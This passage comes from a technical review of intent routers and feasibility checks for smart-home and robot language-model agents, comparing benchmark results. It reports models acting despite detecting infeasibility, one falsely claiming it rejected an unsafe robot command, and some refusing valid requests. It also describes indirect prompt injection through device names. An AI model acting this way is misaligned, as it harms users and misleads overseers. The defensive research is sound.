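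A developer could also make that comparison during generation, by running the router and the generator at the same time and holding the command until the router approves it. This would save no tokens, but requests the agent can carry out would take only as long as the slower of the two calls. None of the studies covered here tests this arrangement.

Early rejection is most useful for agents that would otherwise work for a long time before failing. A router call of DS-IA's size uses 3,263 tokens. Guerin and Guerin estimate that a task with seven tool calls uses 63,000 tokens, so the router saves tokens overall if it rejects more than about 5% of requests. For a task with 18 calls, the threshold is about 1.3%. These thresholds assume that the agent would have worked through the whole task before failing. If it usually noticed the problem after one or two calls, the router would have to reject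 a larger share of requests to save tokens.

A router with no check after generation is hard to justify when commands name their targets, because looking up the names adds so little overhead. Using the router alone may be the only option when the model's output has no names to look up, for example when a robot's model directly controls its motors.

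## Do newer or fine-tuned models still need a separate router?

If the model that writes the commands can recognise impossible requests by itself, a router only adds computation and new errors. For example, when Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini four worked examples and no router, it carried out 83.77% of HomeBench's valid single-device requests and refused 88.36% of the invalid ones. DS-IA, which uses a router, scored 50.40% and 87.04%. But DS-IA ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, so much of the difference probably comes from the models rather than the router.

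A router might still help o3-mini, which failed to refuse 11.64% of the invalid requests. If it removed a third of those failures, as DS-IA's router did with the errors its second stage had let through, the rejection rate would rise by 3.9 points. If 5% of requests are impossible, and acting on one is as bad as failing a valid request, the router would be worth adding only if it lowered the success rate on valid requests by less than 0.2 points. If acting on an impossible request is ten times as bad, the limit is 2 points.

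The best models of late 2026 reject almost all single device commands that they cannot carry out, so a separate router adds little for those commands. But these models still sometimes plan automations that the home cannot support, and some small models act on most of the requests they should refuse.

### Missing devices, physical limits and contradictory times

HomeBench's invalid requests all involve a missing device or function. *SimuHome* covers more ways for a request to be impossible. It has 600 test episodes, half of them infeasible, in a simulated home where temperature, humidity, light and air quality change as devices run. An agent uses tools to look up rooms and devices, send commands and schedule them for later. The infeasible episodes are of three kinds:

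- **Missing resources.** The user wants the humidifier on in a living room that has none.
- **Physical limits.** The user complains that the living room feels like a sauna, but every cooling device is already at its highest setting.
- **Contradictory times.** The user says it is 6 p.m. and wants the kitchen light on in five minutes, at 6:05, but it is not 6 p.m. In other cases, a washing machine cannot finish by the user's deadline.

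To pass, the agent has to recognise the problem and tell the user. The researchers tested 18 models and used a language model to judge their answers. The table shows the percentage of infeasible requests that each of three models handled correctly. An implicit request, such as "the office is so chilly", states a need without specifying an action.

| Infeasible request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
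|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a device | 82 | 78 | 94 |
| Device control | 88 | 72 | 92 |
| Implicit request | 44 | 56 | 50 |
| Schedule for a set time | 12 | 94 | 100 |
| Schedule around when a device finishes | 34 | 76 | 92 |
| Coordinate several devices | 32 | 50 | 44 |

Each figure comes from 50 episodes. GPT-5.1 leads GPT-4.1 by only two episodes on device control and three on implicit requests, and either difference could be due to chance. On schedules for a set time, GPT-5.1 handled all 50 correctly, while GPT-4.1 handled six.

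GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason at length before they answer, and GPT-4.1 does not. Reasoning seems to help most when the agent has to compare times, but it may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.1 is also a newer model. The prompt told every agent to stop and inform the user if the times in a request conflicted, so permission to refuse does not explain the difference.

Reasoning makes GPT-5.1 slower than GPT-4.1. On valid device-control requests, GPT-5.1 took 79 seconds on average and GPT-4.1 took 23. On valid requests to schedule an action for a set time, GPT-5.1 averaged 121 seconds, a long wait for someone who wants a light to come on in ten minutes, while GPT-4.1 averaged 27.

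GPT-5.1 took only 13.5 seconds on the contradictory versions of those schedules, about the same as GPT-4.1 (12.3), presumably because it could stop as soon as it found the conflict. A developer could therefore have a reasoning model check only the times in scheduling requests and leave the rest to a faster model. The researchers did not test this, and clearing a valid schedule might take longer than rejecting a contradictory one.

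### Noticing a problem and acting anyway

*SimuHome* also examined why GPT-4.1 failed on infeasible requests, separating cases where it detected the problem but handled it wrongly from cases where it never detected it.

| Infeasible request | Failures | Detected the problem | Missed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a device | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Device control | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Implicit request | 28 | 23 | 5 |
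| Schedule for a set time | 44 | 4 | 40 |
| Schedule around when a device finishes | 33 | 7 | 25 |
| Coordinate several devices | 34 | 2 | 30 |

The remaining four failures were mistakes by the judge.

In one implicit request, the user wanted the kitchen warmer, but the kitchen had no heat pump. GPT-4.1 identified this and still turned on the heat pump in the living room. This forced grounding was not caused by overlooking something in the home's records.

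These cases are the best argument for separating the decision from the action. After DS-IA rejects an instruction early, the model cannot substitute another device. If software had enforced GPT-4.1's own judgement in this way, its score could have risen from 44% to as much as 90% on infeasible implicit requests, and from 88% to 100% on infeasible device control.

Those are upper limits. GPT-4.1 detected the problems by using tools that let it inspect the home, so a router would need the same information. The "detected" column also includes cases in which the agent broke the rule about informing the user but did not operate another device.

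A separate router would help much less with contradictory times. On schedules for a set time, enforcing GPT-4.1's judgement would raise its score only from 12% to 20%, because the model missed the conflict in 40 of its 44 failures. A router built on the same model would probably miss most of these conflicts too. It might work better to have the model extract the times and ordinary code compare them, as the Intent Engine does with upper and lower bounds.

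Asking GPT-4.1 to check its own work also did little. The researchers prompted it to review its schedules for 85 valid tasks it had failed, every five minutes until the commands ran and again afterwards, and it corrected seven. When it instead received simulator feedback that a device was not in the expected state, it corrected 52. A real home has no perfect detector of such faults, but the result suggests that GPT-4.1 could often repair a plan once something else had found the fault.

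When an agent sends an invalid command to a device, it gets an error at once. In tests of four models, more than 40% of successes on valid device-control requests included a recovery from an invalid tool call. Schedules normally provide no such feedback. The scheduling tool only confirms that it has registered the commands, so the agent gets no error if they fail later.

### Models from late 2026

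The strongest evidence for leaving out the router comes from Wactorz, a working open-source home-automation system. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in Wactorz with the device lists of a real household and a real office. The system's "intent" step only sorts requests by type, such as an immediate command or an automation, so the model that writes the commands has to work out whether the devices exist.

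The device-control test had 116 requests, 39 of which were impossible, typically because they named a device that only the other site had. Claude Sonnet 5 refused all 39 and made one mistake on the 77 possible requests. A router would therefore have had no missed impossible requests to catch in this test, although with only 39 impossible requests, the model's true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%.

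A router that used the same model and read the same device list would also have been expensive. The device-control prompt contains the site's whole device list and averages 28,122 tokens, and calls with this prompt accounted for 81% of what the researchers spent on hosted models. Adding the router would roughly double that part of the bill unless the router and device-control calls shared a cache.

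Sonnet 5 was less reliable at planning automations. When a site could not support the requested automation, Sonnet 5 wrote a plan anyway 20% of the time. In a live test, someone asked for the living-room lights to come on when the living-room door opened. The home had no door sensor, but the system running entirely on Sonnet 5 switched on every light in the house. Two cheaper configurations, which used small local models for some or all of the steps, replied that there was no sensor. This is a single case, but it shows that a model can score perfectly on simple commands and still mishandle other requests.

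Small models made much larger errors, and in both directions:

- Gemma 4 E2B acted on 87.2% of the impossible requests.
- Qwen3.5 2B acted on 66.7% of them.
- Qwen3.5 4B returned no command for 72.7% of the possible requests.
- Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list for all 116 requests, so it "refused" every impossible one without recognising anything.

The last two resemble the heavily pruned models that Zhang and colleagues tested, which refused most requests of any kind. All four would make poor routers as well as poor agents. Gemma 4 12B, a larger local model, did much better, getting 95.7% of the 116 requests right. For a home that must run everything locally, upgrading the main model may be simpler than adding a second one.

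Across all nine models, the impossible requests led to 70 device commands, and 53 of them (76%) named a real device at that site, so a lookup would pass them. In DS-IA's tests, by contrast, a lookup seems to have caught most of the errors. Wactorz requires an exact identifier from the device list, which may make a model that does act more likely to name a real device. Kasnesis and colleagues conclude that restricting the output to valid identifiers cannot solve the problem, and that the model has to be better at judging whether to act. They did not test a separate feasibility check, but their result is a good reason to add one to systems that use small models.

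Requests with less explicit wording remain hard for newer models. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reused the simulator and the three kinds of infeasibility from *SimuHome*, but added pictures and sound, so a user might point at a device and say "Turn that off". Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right outcome on 76.2% of direct commands, 64.8% of scheduling requests and 60.9% of implicit ones. When the user named the device aloud, the model scored 81.0% over all types of request, close to people's 82.1%. About 29% of the requests were infeasible, but the scores combine these with the feasible ones, so they do not show how often the model refused correctly.

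### Training a model to refuse

A developer can also train the acting model on examples of correct refusals. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, the same model DS-IA uses. They fine-tuned it on HomeBench's full training set of 138,917 instructions using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The trained model did better on every type of request than GPT-4o given four examples. It therefore refused more than 87.10% of impossible single-device requests, at least matching DS-IA, and carried out more than 80% of valid ones, versus 50.40% for DS-IA. This comparison is fairer than the one with o3-mini, and stronger evidence against the router, because both systems started from the same model. Even after fine-tuning, success stayed below 70% on mixed requests and on valid requests for several devices, mainly because the model still overlooked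 details in the snapshot or refused things it could do.

The test may overstate the fine-tuned model's ability, though, because, as Masood and colleagues point out, HomeBench's training and test sets share the same homes and sentence templates. Li and colleagues added two kinds of device that the model had not seen in training, and its performance held up, but that is a fairly small change.

Masood and colleagues tested larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on about 22,000 requests adapted from HomeBench and compared it with Trail, their controller with a confidence threshold. On familiar homes and wording, the fine-tuned model was slightly more accurate, at 89.7% against 86.2%. When the home or its description changed, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 69.8%, while Trail's was 85.3%. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of these changes.

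| What changed | Fine-tuned model | Trail |
|---|---|---|
| The needed function is hidden or its availability is unknown | 24.5 | 88.5 |
| A relative change may go outside the allowed range | 47.0 | 99.5 |
| Commands follow another system's vocabulary | 60.0 | 91.5 |
| The whole home is new | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| The home has many more functions | 95.0 | 90.5 |

The first three rows account for almost all of the overall gap. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to refuse for the reasons in its training data, but not to hold back when information was missing. The second row has a simpler explanation. If a user asks for the heating to go up by five degrees, Trail's code adds five to the current setting and checks the result against the limit, while the fine-tuned model has to do both itself.

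These results support including an explicit step for deciding whether to act, but they do not show that this step needs a separate router, because Trail has none. Trail was also faster than the fine-tuned model, with a median of 0.17 seconds per request compared with 0.53. Both systems got about a third of requests wrong in entirely new homes.

A much smaller amount of training can also improve refusals. *SimuHome* fine-tuned two models on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1, 17 for each type of episode. The table shows success rates before and after fine-tuning, in percent.

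| Request | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible question about a device | 32 → 58 | 66 → 88 |
| Infeasible device control | 8 → 30 | 68 → 74 |
| Infeasible schedule for a set time | 0 → 2 | 14 → 32 |
| Feasible device control | 28 → 24 | 52 → 58 |
| Feasible schedule for a set time | 0 → 4 | 18 → 26 |
| Feasible coordination of several devices | 0 → 0 | 16 → 12 |

The largest gain was 26 points, on infeasible questions. The researchers suggest that refusals are easy to imitate because they always follow the same steps of looking up the room, finding that something is missing and telling the user. A valid schedule needs a new calculation for each home. The models do not seem to have improved simply by refusing more often, since success on feasible device control changed by only two or three episodes out of 50. Qwen3-32B still caught only 32% of the contradictory times in fixed-time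 schedules, although the model it learned from caught all of them.

### A fixed snapshot or a live look at the home

Newer agents can also query the home as they work, while a router like DS-IA's has to decide from a snapshot. *SMH-Bench*, published in June 2026, compares the two approaches on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. In the snapshot setting, the model receives a summary of the home's state and answers once. In the querying setting, it starts with basic lists of rooms and devices and uses tools to look up settings and functions before it acts.

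The benchmark has no category for impossible requests. The closest is ambiguous requests, such as a complaint that the dining room feels like a steamer, where the agent has to decide whether to act or ask. The table compares success rates (%) on these requests with those on automation tasks, where the agent sets up a rule for later, such as turning on the hallway light when a sensor detects movement.

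| Model | Ambiguous, snapshot | Ambiguous, querying | Automation, snapshot | Automation, querying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3 | 91.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0 | 84.7 | 65.3 | 49.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.7 | 85.3 | 64.0 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.3 | 85.3 | 52.0 | 64.0 |

Querying improved the handling of ambiguous requests for 12 of the 13 models tested. On automation, seven models did worse with querying, five did better and Sonnet 4.6 stayed the same. The researchers attribute the losses to errors that build up over several steps. The two settings also differ in their prompts and output formats, so access to live information may not explain all the changes in performance.

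This is a problem for a router that sees only a snapshot of the home. When DeepSeek-V3.2 worked from a snapshot, a common mistake was choosing wrongly between acting and asking, a choice routers also have to make. A developer could let the router query the home before it decides. Reading a sensor changes nothing in the home, so the router would still decide before any action. But the queries would add calls and delay to every request. Sonnet 4.6 used about 3,400 tokens per task when it queried the home and 1,200 when it did not.

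Success also depends on the size of the home and the model's ability to reason. With a snapshot, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success fell from 95.3% in simple homes to 83.8% in the most complex one, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 73.3% to 46.7%. Turning off DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning lowered its success by 18.3 points with a snapshot but only 7.3 when it could query the home. A small model that reads a snapshot and answers without reasoning is the cheapest router, but it is likely to be one of the least reliable in a large home.

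## What can a gate of this kind not catch?

An intent router can reach the wrong verdict if the home changes after the check or if its record of the home is wrong. It also cannot tell whether a feasible request is harmful or comes from someone without permission, and text that other people wrote into the record could mislead it. Jin and colleagues did not test DS-IA for any of these four limits. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) measured how a gate for robots handles harmful and unauthorised requests. The evidence on the other three limits comes from web agents, robots and smart-home platforms, so applying it to intent routers is an inference.

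### The home changes after the check

Suppose a user asks to raise the intensity of the study room's dehumidifier by 32%, and the snapshot shows it at 53. While the model is writing `study_room.dehumidifiers.set_intensity(70)`, someone else turns the dehumidifier down to 20. The command still passes all three of DS-IA's checks, but it now more than triples the intensity.

In a table comparing frameworks, Jin and colleagues say DS-IA's main limitation is that it depends on a fresh snapshot, but they leave this out of their closing list of limitations. Their published algorithm uses the same snapshot for both stages, so neither stage would detect a change that happened after the snapshot was taken.

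Security researchers call this gap between check and action "time of check to time of use". In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 banking, travel and office tasks for tool-using agents. In 56 of them, the agent has to read something, such as a calendar, and later act as if it had not changed, which creates an opportunity for error but does not mean an error occurred. One of their remedies merges the check and the action into a single tool, so the model does no reasoning between them. In tests on the messaging service Slack, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

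Web agents can act on outdated information when a page changes after they have read it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on 14 such cases in *Atomicity for Agents*. In one case, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is planning. All ten agents failed. When only the layout changed, agents that clicked at screen coordinates hit whatever had moved there, while three that addressed page elements directly did not. Smart-home commands name their devices, so they should also avoid this error, but naming the device does not help when a value has changed.

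The remedy is to check again immediately before acting. Jiang and colleagues added software to one agent that recorded changes to the page during planning and cancelled the action if it found any. The share of cases that went wrong fell from 100% to 0%, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A warning in the prompt made no difference. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the last check and the action, so a change in that interval could go undetected.

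Their software can also stop the agent because of harmless changes, such as a new advertisement. Homes change often too, so a smart-home system should recheck only what the command depends on. For a lamp, that may just be whether it is still connected, while for the dehumidifier it includes the current setting.

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to a working smart home. Each approved command carries an expiry time and the version of the home's shared record used for the approval. The system rejects the command if the approval has expired or the record has changed since. In live tests it rejected all five stale commands and all five with expired or invalid approvals, with no false rejections. With only five trials of each kind, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 45%. Checking an approval almost always took less than 0.01 milliseconds.

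Having code compare the old and new states is better than showing the model a new snapshot and relying on it to detect the difference. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), agents worked from outdated observations on 65 tasks. Refreshing the observations let the agents complete ten tasks they otherwise failed, but a refresh with its content removed let them complete nine such tasks. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the interruption rather than the new information.

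The right response to a failed recheck depends on what changed. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting an object in a cabinet. If the cabinet has closed since the robot opened it, the robot should open it again. If the robot cannot tell whether it has already put the object inside, it should look before repeating the action.

Rechecking commands cannot correct a router that rejects a request because of outdated information, since the rejected request never produces a command. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) reports this kind of error in text-based tests of models directing a humanoid robot. The rules prohibited movement while the camera was disconnected. In four of five sessions with the full conversation history, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing for up to eight turns after the camera had reconnected. This did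 not happen when the researchers kept only recent messages and a summary of the rest. A router should therefore receive the current state snapshot without the old ones.

A scheduled command can run hours after the gate checks it, so the system should check it again when it is due. The contradictory times in *SimuHome* are a separate problem because the conflict already exists when the user speaks.

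### The record is incomplete or wrong

A router will reject a request to use a new lamp that nobody has registered, even if the home could carry it out. The opposite error occurs when a device stays on the list after it has stopped working. According to *IoTRepair* (2020), the SmartThings platform answered queries about a failed device with its last known state or a default value. *Discovering and Understanding the Security Hazards in the Interactions between IoT Devices* (2018) reports that when someone resets a device while it is offline, the device erases its record of which account it belongs to, but the cloud service keeps its own. The same paper cites earlier work that found design flaws leading to such mismatches in 22 of 24 devices. Manufacturers may have fixed these problems since.

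A request for one of these devices would pass both the router and the verifier, though the command would usually just fail.

Robots often have to build their record from camera images, which leaves more room for error. *SCOPE* (2026) compared planners that received scene graphs (lists of objects and their relationships) with mistakes and missing attributes. One planner used text validation to filter out invalid actions. Of its plans, 61.33% were executable but only 23.00% succeeded, so more than a third could run without achieving the task. SCOPE's own method, which uses errors in plans to correct the scene graph, succeeded on 70.67% of tasks. DS-IA's verifier has the same weakness as the text-validation planner, because it can only compare a command with the record it has.

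In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), the planner produced valid plans for all ten tasks, but the real robot did not fully complete four of them. Perception or localisation (working out where the robot was) caused three of the four failures.

One remedy is to search for a missing item before refusing the instruction. DS-IA treats anything missing from the snapshot as non-existent, which is reasonable for a complete list of devices but not for a robot that has seen only one room. The robot in *Vision to Geometry* (2025) explores every area that might be relevant before concluding that a room does not exist. *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (2026) uses a language model to generate possible locations for a missing object and updates the system's record after the robot has looked. A smart home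 could search for newly connected devices before refusing.

Another remedy is to plan for uncertainty. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives the example of a book so close to a robot's gripper that the robot seems to be holding it. A planner that relies on the image sends the robot to the shelf empty-handed. The paper's system first tries to place the book, then goes to pick it up and places it again, which works whether or not the robot was holding the book at the start. Trying an action to see whether it works is acceptable with a book, but it would be a poor way to handle a lock or an oven.

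Existing tests of routers provide little evidence about this limit because they assume the record is correct. TRUST-NAV uses a fixed map, and in two of his test settings Derner told the models that the lists of objects and capabilities were complete. The closest measurement is HomeBench's retrieval experiment, in which missing information made a model refuse more valid requests, but that model had no router.

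### A possible request can be harmful or unauthorised

DS-IA's router protects against mistakes, such as a request for a device the home does not have, but it has no information about who is speaking or who is standing outside. If the home has a front door with a lock that software can open, "Unlock the front door" passes every existence check, even when it comes from someone calling through an open window.

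Early rejection prevents only the harm that comes from trying to do something impossible, so Jin and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it establishes a "Do No Harm" protocol. Sobczak and colleagues are more careful, and describe TRUST-NAV as a test of grounding failures "rather than physical danger".

Derner's gate has a separate class for unsafe instructions, meaning those that break a stated safety rule or come from someone not entitled to give them. It estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then chooses to execute, ask or refuse, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, compared with 3 for an infeasible one. With his full set of costs, the gate executes only if

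> *p*(clear) > 5 *p*(ambiguous) + 2 *p*(infeasible) + 18 *p*(unsafe)

Suppose an instruction is 94% likely to be clear and 6% likely to be infeasible. The right side is 0.12, so the gate executes it. If the instruction is instead 6% likely to be unsafe, the right side is 1.08 and the gate asks. A router that puts infeasible and unsafe instructions in a single "invalid" class cannot make this distinction.

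Derner tested the gate on 142 unsafe instructions, using three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. The gate refused in 849 of the 852 decisions and asked a question in the other three, then refused those too when a scripted user insisted. But a plain prompt to execute, ask or refuse let through only one unsafe instruction, so the test cannot show that the more elaborate gate is safer. Every model also had the safety rules in its prompt, while DS-IA's router does not have them.

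The gate also held back more harmless requests, executing 72% of clear household instructions straight away, compared with 92% for the plain prompt. It needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one.

Derner also tested an agent that planned without a gate, with and without a code checker that looked for undefined skills, unknown locations and broken numerical limits. Three unsafe instructions got through in each case. The numbers are small, but the result is expected, since an instruction can be unsafe without breaking any of those rules.

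Permissions must be recorded separately. In Zhan and colleagues' system, a policy file lists which devices and operations each software agent may use, and each approval covers a specific device, operation and range of values. KAIJU's permission checks have a similar purpose. But these approvals identify the software agent, not the person who spoke, so a household that wants only adults to unlock the door would also need a reliable way to recognise them.

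To prevent harm, it makes sense to put fixed limits in code and leave only matters of judgement to a model. In one of Bajrami and colleagues' tests, a person was 0.6 metres from the robot, a distance at which its speed limit was 30%. GPT-4o-mini moved the robot forward at 50%, but wrote that it had rejected the command. The researchers recommend enforcing such limits in code, and see a role for language models in rules that are hard to reduce to numbers, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first. A trained guard such as Safety Sentry could cover some of those cases.

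### Text in the record that others wrote

The snapshot may contain names and descriptions written by guests, manufacturers or other software. The model processes them in the same prompt as the user's request, so the wording of a device name could affect its decision. When someone does this deliberately, security researchers call it indirect prompt injection.

Misleading content in the snapshot can affect both of DS-IA's stages, because both prompts contain the snapshot. As with the router's other errors, the verifier can correct many wrong passes but no wrong rejections. Most seriously, a misled generator could write a command for a real device that the user never mentioned, and the verifier would let it through.

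The main defence is to keep the final test in ordinary code, which compares names as strings and does not follow instructions contained in them. But the code has to check more than whether a name exists. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, software also checks the application's authorisation rules before each call. A suitable rule would require approval to unlock the door, whatever the model had read.

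The code also needs trustworthy data. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that a record can later authorise an action even if it was based on untrusted tool output or written under a permission that has since been withdrawn. Permissions should therefore be stored where device names and tool outputs cannot change them. Li, Liang and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, similarly requires software to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted if they come from an untrusted server.

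### Is the router a "semantic firewall"?

Jin and colleagues call their router a "semantic firewall". A network firewall sits between two networks and applies set rules to the traffic, such as which addresses may connect. The router similarly sits in front of the generator.

The router relies on a model's judgement, and in DS-IA's ablation it seems to have passed more than half of the impossible single-device requests. It has no rules about who may do what, and the text it reads can affect its decisions. Like a web form check that rejects 31 February as a date, it catches honest mistakes but shouldn't be relied on to keep intruders out. The verifier is more like a firewall because it applies fixed rules, but those rules cover only what exists.
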